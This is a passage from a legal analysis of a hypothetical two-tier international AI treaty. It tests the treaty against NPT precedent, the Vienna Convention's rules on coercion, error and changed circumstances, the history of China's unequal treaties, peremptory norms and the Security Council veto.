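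Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the conference's failure on a single regional issue. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five powers' unwillingness to talk seriously about disarmament. The second explanation fits the drafting history better. Negotiators had already diluted the disarmament text before the deadlock over Iran, so the absence of a final clash over Article VI does not mean that the other parties were satisfied. Six months later Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found the parties divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The failure leaves Article VI, the undertaking of 2000 and the parties' legal duties unchanged.

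### Whether broken promises release the others

If the five nuclear-weapon states have broken Article VI, a non-nuclear-weapon state might want to stop performing its own obligations under the treaty. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows this only for a material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The NPT predates the Convention, so the rule applies to it as customary law. Article VI probably qualifies as essential, since the non-aligned states made disarmament a condition of the treaty from 1965 onwards.

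The remedies are less promising. The other parties could suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement, but the accused state's allies would have to agree. A party specially affected by the breach could suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. That would help Egypt little against the United States, because Egypt would still owe every other party its duty not to build a bomb.

The remaining possibility, and the most relevant to arms control, is that any innocent party may suspend a treaty for itself if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". The drafters of the Convention had disarmament treaties in mind, where one state's secret rearmament endangers all the others. Failure to disarm is different because the five nuclear-weapon states already had their weapons when the others joined, and slow negotiations leave everyone in roughly the same position. A government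 would have a stronger case for suspension if one of the five greatly enlarged its arsenal while refusing to negotiate.

A party that invoked Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties over disarmament would have to prove that the nuclear-weapon states had breached Article VI of the NPT. Those states could point to the fall in warheads worldwide, from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, according to a count cited by Geo News. They could add that the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, knowing how little Article VI had achieved by then. No party appears to have invoked Article 60 on this ground. A government that wants to be free of the NPT can more easily use its withdrawal clause.

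### Who may hold what

Even the treaty's division between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states is disputed. The United States keeps nuclear weapons in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, trains their forces to use them and discusses nuclear policy with its allies. Russia began a similar arrangement with Belarus in 2023. Critics, including the Non-Aligned Movement, say that this "nuclear sharing" breaks the treaty's bans on transferring and receiving nuclear weapons or control over them. NATO governments answer that no such transfer takes place in peacetime, and the United States has argued that the treaty would no longer apply in a war.

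Hood tests these claims against the treaty's wording, its drafting records and fifty years of practice. She rejects the wartime argument because the withdrawal clause implies that the treaty continues to apply during extraordinary events until a state withdraws, and because the parties agreed in 1985 that the treaty's aim was to prevent proliferation "under any circumstances". She finds the text too ambiguous to settle the questions of stationing, training and joint planning.

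The ambiguity was largely deliberate. American negotiators looked for wording that the Soviets could accept and that would still permit NATO's arrangements. They explained their reading to Moscow and to their allies, but Hood found no evidence that the full Geneva committee ever discussed it. Washington published this reading eight days after the treaty opened for signature, by which time 56 states had signed. A Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that his country had signed without knowing of it.

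The consent argument is weakened because Sweden and the United States consented to the same text while expecting different things from it. Sweden agreed to the words of Articles I and II, and an American interpretation it had never seen could not bind it, but this does not prove that Sweden's own reading was correct. During the negotiations, India had complained that there "cannot be three categories of nations", meaning nuclear states, their allies and everyone else. In practice, the NPT has allowed for all three categories.

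Hood thinks the critics would do better to rely on Article VI. She argues that serious movement towards disarmament would by now have required NATO to start giving up its sharing arrangements, and that Russia's deployment in Belarus was a step backwards. The argument is stronger against Russia, which created a new arrangement, than against NATO, because a duty to negotiate is hard to turn into a date for ending an old one. The 2026 conference did not help. According to Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash*, its final draft avoided growing concerns about nuclear deterrence among American allies.

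### Writing a promise that excluded states could enforce

On the NPT precedent, the hypothetical AI agreement would be lawful between states that freely ratified it, so what they could demand of each other would depend on its wording. The drafters could name the two privileged states, or they could admit any state where a developer had trained a model above some threshold before a set date. As with the NPT, choosing a date already past would prevent a race to qualify. But a training run is harder to prove than a nuclear explosion, because a company may not disclose how much computation it used and may have spread the work over several countries. A capability test with no date would be worse, because a state could qualify by building what the treaty was supposed to stop. Belfield's chip agreement avoids that incentive by admitting states based on how well they regulate.

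The excluded states should also scrutinise the first clause, which provides that the named states "may" train large models. The NPT contains no equivalent permission for nuclear weapons. A safer text would restrict the other parties and add that nothing in it recognises a right to train above the ceiling. It should also define sharing. If an American company copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) to a German government data centre, Germany would have a frontier model without having trained one. The hypothetical agreement doesn't specify whether that is allowed, and governments should settle such questions in the text before signing.

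In return, the excluded states get civilian access to models and a promise to negotiate a common ceiling. The NPT's equivalents are too vague to enforce. The following terms, with illustrative figures, would give a court something to apply:

| Subject | In the NPT | In an enforceable AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Access to technology | "Fullest possible exchange" | Users in every party get each civilian model within 90 days of its release in a named state, at the same price |
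| Negotiations | In good faith, "at an early date" | The named states open talks within six months and present a draft within two years |
| Failure to agree | No stated consequence | After five years, a fixed limit applies to the named states' own training runs |
| Disputes | No right to go to court | Any party may sue 90 days after sending a written complaint |

The access clause covers each new release because a promise tied to one technology can become worthless, as Article V's promise to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions did. The complaint procedure would treat a written complaint left unanswered for 90 days as a dispute. This would prevent a repeat of the Marshall Islands' defeat at the International Court of Justice, which dismissed the country's cases because it found no dispute.

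The consequence of failure needs the most care. Releasing the excluded states from the ceiling would give them leverage, but it would also allow more states to train models considered dangerous under the treaty. Limiting the named states would punish the right parties without making the world less safe. However, inspectors would need access to American and Chinese data centres to check that limit, so the hypothetical agreement would have to drop its exemption for those centres.

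The United States and China might well refuse this, as the British government did when it ruled out another disarmament case. An excluded government would then have only a political promise of a common ceiling, so it should sign only if the treaty's other benefits would justify the restriction even if no common ceiling followed.

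## Checking whether consent was coerced

A government might sign the hypothetical AI agreement on terms it thinks are bad because a stronger state has threatened it. For most of history, such a threat did not invalidate a treaty. Rasmussen (2025), in *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars*, explains that jurists thought this rule was necessary because if a losing state could disown its peace treaty, the winner would have no reason to stop before it had destroyed the loser. European powers relied on the same rule to hold China to treaties they had obtained by threatening invasion. States gave up the rule only after they had outlawed war, in the Paris pact of 1928 and then in the UN Charter.

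### Mistakes, deceit and threats

The Vienna Convention now lists the defects that can undo a state's consent, five of which matter here. The table follows the British foreign ministry's published text (FCDO, 1980).

| Article | Defect | Effect | Can the state's later conduct cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Error about a fact essential to the state's consent | The state may challenge its consent | Yes |
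| 49 | Fraud by another negotiating state | The state may challenge its consent | Yes |
| 50 | Another negotiating state bribed its representative | The state may challenge its consent | Yes |
| 51 | Someone coerced its representative personally | The consent has no legal effect | No |
| 52 | Unlawful threat or use of force procured the treaty | The treaty is void | No |

Suppose the United States and China tell other governments that a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP has designed a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and an excluded state signs their treaty for that reason. The state could plead error if the test was faulty, or fraud if the two governments had invented the result. An honest but wrong forecast about the next decade's models would support neither plea, because an error must concern something the state believed to exist at the time. A state also cannot plead error if the circumstances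 put it on notice of a possible mistake. MIRI's team says the numbers in its draft treaty are guesses, so a party to that treaty could hardly plead error later because the ceiling was in the wrong place.

Article 51 protects the negotiator personally. Lawyers usually cite the example of Emil Hácha, the president of Czechoslovakia, whom German leaders bullied overnight in Berlin in March 1939 until he signed away his country's independence. Threats to harm a negotiator's family or to ruin her career by exposing a private secret would also count. Article 52 deals with threats to the country she represents.

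### Void, whatever the victim does later

For the first three defects, the state can challenge the treaty or keep it. Under Article 45, it loses the right to challenge once it knows the facts and either expressly accepts the treaty or behaves as though it were valid. Article 45 does not extend to coercion, so a state that signed under threat of bombing could comply for twenty years and its original signature would still have no legal effect.

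This is stricter than most contract law, which lets a victim of duress choose to keep the bargain. Two of the jurists who worked on the Convention for the International Law Commission, the UN's expert drafting body, would have given coerced states the same choice. The Commission instead followed an earlier draft by Hersch Lauterpacht, who had written in 1953 that the acquiescence of the coerced party was "irrelevant". Rasmussen gives deterrence as the main reason. A state has less to gain from threats if it cannot secure the proceeds by treaty, and other states may have a duty not to recognise the result.

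A government that is still afraid may "accept" a treaty for the same reason it signed, so its later conduct is weak evidence that it consented freely. The Commission pointed out that a state which did want to keep the treaty could decide this as an equal once the threat had gone, in effect making a new treaty.

A state that proves coercion cannot keep only the parts of the treaty it likes, such as a promise of chips, while dropping others, such as the ceiling on training. It may ask the state that coerced it to restore the earlier position as far as possible, but the coercing state cannot ask for the same. In a treaty with many parties, Article 69 limits these effects to relations between the coerced state and the others, so one coerced signature would not invalidate the whole AI agreement.

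The Convention sets out a procedure for claiming that a treaty is void, although the word "void" suggests that no ruling is needed. The state making the claim must notify the other parties and wait, normally for three months. If one of them objects and they find no solution within a year, either side can start conciliation, which produces a non-binding report. Rasmussen considers it a close question whether other states may disregard the treaty before an authoritative body has ruled, and concludes, with qualifications, that they should wait.

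The procedure would be of little use against the United States, which has not joined the Convention, or China, which joined with a reservation excluding the article on conciliation. An excluded state should therefore want the AI agreement itself to give a court the power to decide disputes about its validity.

### What the Vienna conference did about economic pressure

Delegates from 103 countries negotiated the Convention in Vienna in 1968 and 1969, and they disagreed about the meaning of "force" in Article 52. Many developing countries had recently become independent and still depended on their former rulers for trade and aid. With support from the Soviet bloc, they argued that a state could lose its freedom of decision without any use of armed force. Nineteen states proposed an amendment that would have expressly included economic and political pressure. Western governments insisted that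 "force" meant armed force.

According to Ding's *Unequal Treaties Revisited* (2026), the sponsors eventually withdrew the amendment, and the United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties adopted a separate *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion* as a compromise. The declaration reaffirms sovereign equality, deplores the fact that states have sometimes had to conclude treaties under pressure, and condemns such pressure in any form. But it is not binding and does not invalidate any treaty. The conference asked the Secretary-General to bring it to the attention of the UN's main organs, and he sent it to the General Assembly in a letter in October 1969 (United Nations, 1969).

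The developing states thus obtained a condemnation but no remedy. This makes it hard to argue that "force" in Article 52 always included economic pressure, because the states that wanted this asked for an amendment and did not get it.

### Iceland's complaint about the Royal Navy

The leading case on coercion arose from a fishing dispute between Britain and Iceland. In 1958 Iceland claimed exclusive fishing rights up to 12 miles from its coast. British trawlers kept fishing inside the limit, and Royal Navy ships protecting them had several incidents with the Icelandic coastguard. The two governments settled the dispute in 1961 through an exchange of notes, a form of treaty. Iceland promised six months' notice of any further extension and agreed that either side could take a dispute about it to the International Court of Justice. Britain sued in April 1972, after Iceland decided to extend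 its limit to 50 miles.

Iceland refused to appear before the International Court of Justice in *Fisheries Jurisdiction (United Kingdom v. Iceland)* (1973). Its foreign minister instead wrote to the Court that the 1961 exchange of notes had taken place "under extremely difficult circumstances", when the Royal Navy had been using force. The Court treated this remark as a possible "veiled charge of duress" and had little doubt that an agreement concluded under the threat or use of force is void. The judges were stating a rule of customary law, since the Vienna Convention did not enter into force until 1980.

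The judges nevertheless rejected the charge. They wrote that a court could not consider such a serious accusation based on "a vague general charge unfortified by evidence", and found that the two governments had negotiated "on the basis of perfect equality and freedom of decision".

The record of the talks only partly supports the finding of "perfect equality". Iceland put forward several drafts of its own, including one with the six-month notice period. But it resisted Britain's demand that either party alone could go to the Court, and gave way after about ten weeks. It also accepted Britain's demand for a binding agreement registered with the UN. This looks like hard bargaining, in which a country of fewer than 200,000 people conceded the points that mattered most to Britain.

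The only dissenter was the Mexican judge Padilla Nervo (1973), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Padilla Nervo*. He saw no need for documents showing what kind of force the navy had used, because Britain's own application acknowledged the incidents and the mere presence of warships could be enough pressure. This is a fair point, since Article 52 covers threats as well as attacks. But he also said that diplomatic notes from a strong power can have the same effect as force, and that even its insistence on having its view accepted can be a form of pressure. If a court adopted that test, few treaties between large and small states would be safe from challenge.

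A government that signs under threat should keep a record of who made the threat, when, and what they demanded. It should also appear in court to present that record, which Iceland did not do.

### Whether economic coercion should count today

The compromise of 1969 has come under strain because the United States has used tariffs to obtain agreements that go well beyond trade. In October 2025 it announced deals with Malaysia and Cambodia. Ding notes that Cambodia promised not to contest certain American tax measures at the World Trade Organization (WTO), while the United States promised almost nothing equivalent. In *Reciprocal in Name Only*, Appleton examined nine such agreements and found that partners promised to align their export controls with those of the United States and to adopt equivalent restrictions when it limits trade with a third country on economic or security grounds. Such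 promises could be used to restrict the sale of AI chips.

Ding argues that the law has fallen behind practice because coercion now works mainly through access to markets and control of supply chains, which may leave a small country as little choice as a gunboat once did. Institude's *From Multilateralism to Power Politics* makes a similar argument and adds that such agreements can limit a state's ability to seek a remedy afterwards. Article 52 leaves some room for development because it defines unlawful force by reference to the Charter. If states came to read the Charter's ban on force more broadly, more treaties would be void.

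The rule that voids treaties procured by the threat or use of force has not so far been extended to economic coercion. In 1945 the San Francisco conference rejected a Brazilian proposal to extend the United Nations Charter's ban on force to economic measures. The United Nations Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970 recalls a duty to refrain from economic coercion against a state's political independence, but deals with the threat or use of force separately. Economic coercion may therefore be unlawful without making a treaty void.

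The practical objection is that nobody has found a good line between coercion and ordinary bargaining. Every trade negotiator implies that her country will withhold something if the talks fail. If that counted as coercion, almost any trade agreement could be void, and the weaker party would lose the agreement's benefits even if it wanted to keep them. A narrower reform might cover only pressure that is itself unlawful, such as a tariff that breaks a WTO commitment, and let the victim choose whether to keep the treaty. This seems the most workable proposal, but it would require new law because Article 52 currently covers only armed force.

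In 2025 the United States threatened to suspend military aid to Ukraine while seeking an agreement on its minerals. TRT World Research Centre's *Coercion and Consequences* discusses whether such a threat counts as force. It probably does not, because a state that stops sending weapons is not attacking anyone. Just Security raises another possibility, that a state might taint a treaty by exploiting another state's unlawful attack, in this case Russia's. Article 52 does not say that the force must come from a party to the treaty. Ukraine would still have to show that Russia's invasion procured the minerals agreement, and Rasmussen argues that this requires a fairly direct connection, more than the fact that the agreement would never have existed without the war.

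A threat can also be partly economic and partly military. The Sunday Guardian reported that the United States had threatened eight European allies with tariffs that would last until it obtained Greenland, which is part of the Danish realm. Tariffs alone would not invalidate a treaty ceding the island. But President Trump had declined in January 2025 to rule out military force, and Denmark could argue that it signed such a treaty because of that threat.

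Iran is the closest case to arms control. Opinio Juris' *Bombs for Bargains* (2026) considers a treaty that Iran might sign under prolonged military action, a naval blockade and explicit threats. These clearly involve armed force, so the dispute would be about whether that force was lawful, since Article 52 does not invalidate a treaty obtained through lawful self-defence or force authorised by the Security Council.

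### Four ways to press a state to sign

Suppose the United States and China ask Brazil to join the hypothetical two-tier agreement, and Brazil hesitates because it wants to train its own frontier models. The two governments could apply increasing pressure:

| Step | What they tell Brazil | If Brazil then signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If it joins, they will sell it 100,000 advanced chips a year at a discount | Valid |
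| 2 | If it stays out, they will sell it no advanced chips | Valid |
| 3 | If it stays out, they will close their markets to its goods and freeze its assets | Valid under present law, despite the 1969 Declaration |
| 4 | If it stays out, they will strike its largest data centres | Void |

Brazil can refuse the offer in step 1 without losing anything it already has. Article 50 would apply only if one of the two governments bribed Brazil's negotiator.

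Step 2 is clause 5 of the hypothetical agreement, which forbids parties from selling chips to non-parties. The ban could hurt Brazil badly, but a refusal to sell is not armed force, and states have no general duty to trade with one another.

The two sides of the debate disagree about step 3. China alone buys more than a quarter of Brazil's exports, so a Brazilian government might feel it had no choice. The sanctions might break trade commitments, and Brazil could seek a remedy for that while remaining bound by the AI agreement. It might fail to show that they were also an unlawful intervention in its affairs. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice did not accept that an American trade embargo, the end of economic aid and a 90 per cent cut in Nicaragua's sugar quota broke the rule against intervention. The answer would change if the two powers enforced their sanctions by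 blockading Brazilian ports, because a blockade is a use of armed force.

At step 4 Brazil's signature is void, even if no strike takes place. A threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful, and a strike on another country's data centres would be unlawful unless self-defence or a Security Council decision justified it. Brazil would also have to prove that it consented because of the threat. If its congress had approved the treaty a month before anyone mentioned air strikes, the claim would probably fail.

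If the claim succeeded, the ceiling would not bind Brazil, but clause 5 would cut off its chip supply because it would be a non-party. Brazil would then be back at step 2. A later government that wanted to join would have to sign again, without being threatened.

Coercion is harder to judge when a threat names no particular state. If Washington announced that the MIRI draft's "reasonable measures" against projects in non-party states included air strikes, a state with a large undeclared cluster could argue that it had signed to avoid being bombed. A state without such a cluster would find it much harder to show that the announcement had procured its signature.

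## Whether inequality alone can void a treaty

Suppose Brazil signs the hypothetical AI agreement to get chips, without being threatened, and ten years later a new government decides the bargain was a bad one. The agreement bars Brazil from training large models, requires it to admit inspectors to its data centres and permanently excludes it from the list of named states. Under the doctrine of unequal treaties, terms this one-sided make a treaty invalid even if the weaker party agreed freely. China, the Soviet Union and many former colonies have relied on versions of this doctrine, but no international court has ruled on it.

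### Unequal treaties before they were a grievance

Early writers on the law of nations used "unequal treaty" for an ordinary kind of agreement. Li (2016), in *Equal or Unequal*, explains that Grotius called a treaty equal if both sides gained the same advantages and unequal if they did not. The inequality could favour either side, so a great power that promised to help a weak neighbour without asking for anything in return had made an unequal treaty. Vattel likewise applied the term to treaties whose parties do not promise each other the same or equivalent things.

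Grotius and Christian Wolff did not think that inequality made a treaty invalid. Wolff, the German philosopher on whom Vattel drew, wrote that a treaty's validity did not depend on its fairness, provided there was no defect in how the parties had agreed to it. Grotius upheld even unjust terms that a victor had imposed.

Pufendorf added that a treaty is also unequal if it makes one party inferior to the other. A state that lets foreign officials try cases in its territory gives up part of its authority, while one that sells its tin too cheaply has only made a bad exchange. The loss of authority became the main grievance in China.

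### What the treaties imposed on China

The Treaty of Nanjing ended the First Opium War in 1842. China ceded Hong Kong to Britain, opened five ports to British trade and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars. Other powers soon obtained treaties of their own. *China in the age of unequal treaties* puts the total at over five hundred by the 1900s, although it questions the nationalist account of the period as one long humiliation.

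*What Happened to Unequal Treaties?* (Craven, 2005) describes the terms these treaties shared. Foreigners were exempt from Chinese courts and answered to their own consuls, an arrangement called extraterritoriality. A British merchant who assaulted a docker in Shanghai would face a British consul, while a Chinese merchant in London had no such privilege. The treaties also fixed China's import duties at 5 per cent and usually had no time limit.

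Most of these treaties contained a most-favoured-nation clause, which gave each power any advantage China granted to another. This made the terms very hard to change one treaty at a time. When the United States agreed in 1928 to give up its limits on Chinese tariffs, Japan dismissed the concession as an "empty gesture". American traders could still claim the low rates as long as any other power kept them.

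Craven separates three complaints that critics often run together: that the treaties lowered China's status by taking away its jurisdiction, that foreign powers obtained several of them by force, and that nearly all the rights belonged to one side. Modern law offers a remedy only for the use of force. Diplomatic equality was also compatible with unequal terms. Craven points out that Britain insisted on its own equality with China, and its treaty of 1858 excused the British ambassador from any ceremony implying a lower rank than the Chinese emperor's.

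### Belgium's case against China

In 1926 China denounced its 1865 treaty with Belgium. It was a good test of the doctrine because Belgium had not fought China, although it had copied terms that others had won by war. As Woolsey (1927) reported in *China's Termination of Unequal Treaties*, Belgian nationals in China had extraterritorial rights and a fixed tariff. The treaty had no end date, and under Article 46 only Belgium could ask for revision, every ten years.

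China nevertheless gave notice in April 1926 that the treaty would end on 27 October, when its ten-year period expired, and proposed a new one based on "equality and reciprocity". Belgium replied that Article 46 gave China no such right, though it was willing in principle to revise the treaty later. The two governments then came close to a temporary arrangement. China offered six months of mutual most-favoured-nation treatment, but Belgium wanted the right to renew the arrangement indefinitely. The talks failed on 5 November, and China declared the treaty terminated the next day.

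Belgium applied to the Permanent Court of International Justice later that month. Both states had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction over treaty disputes, but China refused to take part. It argued that Article 46 was one of the treaty's injustices, and that no nation could let judges decide whether it was entitled to basic equality. If an international body had to hear the dispute, China preferred the Assembly of the League of Nations, which could advise members to reconsider treaties that had become "inapplicable".

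On 8 January 1927 the president of the Permanent Court of International Justice (1927) ordered interim protection for Belgians in China. Until the court gave judgment, the Chinese authorities could arrest a Belgian suspected of a crime only through a consul. He reasoned that if the treaty was still in force, money could not make good a breach of such rights. Belgium soon reopened talks and asked him to withdraw the order, and Woolsey understood that he had done so.

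The case never reached judgment. Belgium and China signed a preliminary treaty in Nanjing on 22 November 1928, Belgium withdrew its claim, and the Permanent Court of International Justice (1929) removed the case from its list the following May. The Court noted that China had taken no step in the proceedings.

China might well have lost, because the wording of Article 46 was against it and, as Woolsey observed, all but two of the judges came from countries with similar interests in China. Craven adds that the court might have had Germany in mind, which was agitating against the Treaty of Versailles and could have used a ruling that states may denounce unequal terms. But the denunciation worked as a bargaining move, since Belgium negotiated a replacement treaty within about two years.

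### How Japan and China ended their treaties

Japan had signed similar treaties in the 1850s and 1860s. It spent decades rewriting its laws on Western lines and then renegotiated. Britain agreed in 1894 to give up its consular courts, which closed in 1899, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. Japan never had to establish that the old treaties were void, but it had to let foreign governments decide when its laws had become good enough.

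They set China the same condition in treaties of 1902 and 1903, which promised to end extraterritoriality once China had reformed its legal system. In 1926 an international commission still could not recommend immediate abolition. By then Germany, Austria and Hungary had lost their privileges because of the First World War.

Britain and the United States gave up their extraterritorial rights in China by treaty in 1943. Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, presented this as an example of the principles the Allies were fighting for. Craven thinks the main cause was Japan's intervention in China, since consular courts made little sense under Japanese occupation. China got rid of these rights through war, pressure and new agreements, and no court or treaty power accepted that the original terms had been invalid.

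### Why the Vienna Convention has no rule on unequal treaties

Soviet jurists turned the grievance into a general doctrine. Kozhevnikov, for example, argued that states' duty to keep their treaties did not extend to "annexationist and enslaving agreements". The People's Republic of China went further in the late 1960s, when it put two treaties it had not signed, the NPT and the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests, on its list of unequal treaties.

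Former colonies wanted the Vienna Convention to recognise unequal treaties as an exception to the duty to keep agreements. According to Li, the International Law Commission declined to include the concept in its draft, and the exception was rejected. Under Article 42, a state may challenge a treaty's validity only on grounds that the Convention provides. These include coercion by force (Article 52) and conflict with a peremptory norm (Article 53), but not inequality. Article 62 allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances.

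Four scholars have considered whether anything more remains of the doctrine. Ingrid Detter was the most sympathetic. Li cites her 1966 argument that a treaty relationship without reciprocity infringes a state's sovereignty. Lucius Caflisch concluded in 1992 that the doctrine was a political argument with no legal status of its own, because nobody can say how equal a treaty has to be. For example, a state may accept a bad fishing agreement in return for a good one on trade.

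Anne Peters' 2012 encyclopedia article distinguishes unequal terms from inequality in how a treaty was made. This distinction helps explain why the Convention regulates the making of treaties but has no general rule on the balance of their terms. Craven agrees that complaints about sovereignty and reciprocity no longer have legal force. But he doubts that this solved the problem, because lawyers reached the result by defining both ideas so narrowly that no treaty could violate them.

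Caflisch is right about validity, but his argument about measurement is weaker than he suggests. A judge can see, without measuring inequality, that Article 46 of the Belgian treaty allowed only one side to ask for changes. A bigger problem is that a rule against one-sided terms would also void treaties that favour the weaker party, such as a gift of aid or a promise of protection. Li proposes a narrow exception for terms that seriously impair a state's independence, such as restrictions on jurisdiction over its own territory, but accepts that the Convention does not let a state escape a treaty for lack of reciprocity alone.

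### When changed circumstances release a state

Lawyers once applied the doctrine of changed circumstances (*rebus sic stantibus*) much more broadly than they do now. In 1870 Russia renounced the clauses of an 1856 peace treaty that restricted it in the Black Sea. The other powers declared in London that no state could free itself from a treaty without the other parties' consent, but they then consented to the change, so Russia, which was strong enough to insist, still got what it wanted.

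Article 62 replaced this with a strict test. A state that wants to terminate a treaty or withdraw from it must show all of the following:

- The circumstances that existed when the parties made the treaty have changed fundamentally.
- The parties did not foresee the change.
- The original circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent.
- The change radically transforms the extent of the duties still to be performed.

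Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state end a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but not if the treaty fixes a boundary or the state's own breach caused the change. If the state succeeds, the treaty ends from then on but is still treated as valid for the period before.

The International Court of Justice has applied this test sparingly. In the 1973 Fisheries Jurisdiction case, it accepted that Article 62 largely restates customary law, but held that new fishing techniques did not release Iceland from its agreement to go to court. In 1992 Hungary gave notice to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube, later citing the end of communism and new environmental knowledge, among other changes, to defend its decision. The Court found in 1997 that the political conditions of the 1970s had not been an essential basis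 of consent, and that advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen.

A state that wants to leave an unequal AI agreement would find it hard to rely on a fundamental change of circumstances. Inequality that existed from the start is not a change, and Caflisch allows the argument only where later events have made an equal treaty unequal. Suppose a ban on large training runs costs Brazil 0.1 per cent of its national income in the first year and 5 per cent fifteen years later, because most industries have come to depend on models of that size. Brazil could argue that the same words now impose a far heavier burden, but the other parties would reply that everyone had foreseen rapid progress in AI, since it was the reason for the treaty. Brazil would have a better argument if something happened outside the treaty's assumptions, such as research proving that a model's size has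 nothing to do with its danger. Even then, Brazil would have to show that its duty had become essentially different, although it would still be a duty not to train large models.

### Whether sovereign equality is a peremptory norm

A more ambitious argument relies on Article 53, under which a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm at the time of its conclusion, even if the parties consented to it. According to this argument, if sovereign equality is such a norm, states cannot consent to a treaty that denies it, and the formal defence of the two-tier agreement fails.

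The drafting history gives this argument some support. In its 1966 commentary, the International Law Commission recorded that some members had mentioned treaties violating the equality of states as possible examples of conflict with a peremptory norm. It is also hard to see how a peremptory ban on aggression could work if some states had no equal right to exist. But the Commission's 2022 list of peremptory norms does not include sovereign equality. This omission counts against the argument but is not decisive, because the list is expressly incomplete.

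The more serious difficulty is that the argument would invalidate major existing treaties. If sovereign equality forbids unequal duties, the NPT is void, and if it forbids unequal votes, so are the Security Council provisions of the UN Charter, which itself proclaims the principle. The treaties' age would not protect them, because under Article 64 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a new peremptory norm also ends earlier treaties that conflict with it.

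A determined critic could accept that result. Scott's *The problem of unequal treaties in contemporary international law* (2008) counts the Charter and the NPT among five major treaties affected by the problem. But her complaint is that powerful states have gone back on the political bargains surrounding these treaties. That is a reason to hold those states to the bargains, and it does not show that the treaties were void.

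A norm also becomes peremptory only if the international community as a whole accepts that no treaty may depart from it. Almost every state has joined the Charter and the NPT, and the NPT's parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. The NPT's text creates two classes of party, and governments openly defend them as lawful. This is strong evidence that they do not regard a ban on unequal terms as peremptory. Violations do not always count against a norm when governments deny them or call them something else, as they usually do with torture.

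A narrower norm would be easier to defend, such as one that forbids treaties that permanently deprive a state of its legal capacity, for example by letting a foreign government legislate for it on every subject. Even this norm would need an exception for states that choose to merge, as East Germany did in 1990. The norm would not invalidate a limit on training runs, because a state under such a limit could still make treaties, bring claims and govern itself. The Permanent Court took a similar view of limits on sovereignty in its 1923 *Wimbledon* judgment, which treated the right to enter into binding agreements as an attribute of sovereignty.

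The Commission's list includes self-determination, the right of peoples to choose their political status and pursue their own development. An excluded state might therefore do better to argue that the AI agreement violates that right. It would have to explain why a ban on large models differs from the many other treaties that restrict economic activity, which would be difficult for a state that had joined freely and could withdraw.

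### Historical echoes in a two-tier AI agreement

Several terms of the hypothetical agreement resemble those that China fought to end. The table compares them with the usual terms of China's treaties and with Article 46 of its treaty with Belgium.

| Term | China's treaties | Hypothetical AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Usually no end date | No end date, but a right to withdraw |
| Revision | Belgium alone could ask for it | Every party has a vote in the conference, and the named states must negotiate a common ceiling |
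| Reciprocity | Nearly all duties fell on China | The other parties accept the ceiling and inspections in return for civilian access to models |
| Foreign officials | Consuls tried their own nationals | Inspectors enter data centres in the other parties only |

The lack of reciprocity in inspections is the closest parallel, and immunity for the inspectors would make it closer. The hypothetical agreement does not mention immunity, but inspectors often have it so that a host government cannot arrest them for what they find. Suppose an American inspector in São Paulo copied a company's trade secrets and sold them. If she had full immunity, a Brazilian court could not try her unless that immunity was waived. Brazilian inspectors, meanwhile, could not enter a data centre in Virginia.

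Extraterritoriality went much further than immunity for inspectors, because it covered ordinary foreign residents and ordinary crimes. Under the AI agreement, an American engineer living in São Paulo would still be subject to Brazilian law. The Chemical Weapons Convention also gives inspectors immunity, but every party must admit them, and the head of the inspecting organisation can waive their immunity where it would impede justice. If the AI agreement had both of these rules, it would bear little resemblance to extraterritoriality.

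The resemblance would not make the agreement void. A court hearing a claim of coercion might examine very one-sided terms more closely, but Caflisch rejected the idea that such terms suggest a lack of free consent. Brazil would probably be in breach if it denounced the treaty as China did in 1926, without using the withdrawal clause.

The history would be more useful to Brazil before it signed. In *From unequal treaties to differential treatment*, De Jonge (2014) answers Craven by pointing out that states in recent negotiations have addressed inequality by giving some parties special treatment, particularly in trade and environmental law. Brazil could ask for free access to models, paid help with inspections and a right for any party to call for revision. Once these terms were in the treaty, Brazil could enforce them without having to prove that the rest was unfair.

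## Justifying privileged votes such as the Security Council veto

Brazil could negotiate good terms and later lose them if other governments controlled the body that could change the rules. The MIRI draft creates that risk because only the United States and China would have votes at first. The closest precedent is the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a decision that the other fourteen members support. Simpson calls this kind of arrangement "legalised hegemony", meaning that lesser powers recognise the legal privileges of a powerful elite. They recognised the veto in 1945 after a long dispute, and supporters of a two-state AI council would need much the same arguments as the veto's supporters used then.

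### How the votes work

Under Article 23 of the UN Charter, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently on the Security Council. The text still lists the "Republic of China" and the Soviet Union, although the People's Republic of China took over the Chinese seat in 1971 and Russia took over the Soviet seat in 1991. The General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms. In Article 24, all UN members "confer" on the Council primary responsibility for peace and agree that it acts on their behalf.

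Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, the Security Council needs any nine votes for procedural decisions and nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members" for all others. *The Yalta Voting Formula* (1945) noted that the founding conference left open what would happen if a great power abstained. Council members came to accept that an abstention does not block a decision, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. A non-procedural resolution therefore passes if nine members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it.

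A single permanent member can block a Security Council resolution. The elected members can do so on their own only if seven of the ten withhold support, because a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes. For the same reason, the five permanent members need the support of at least four elected members to pass one.

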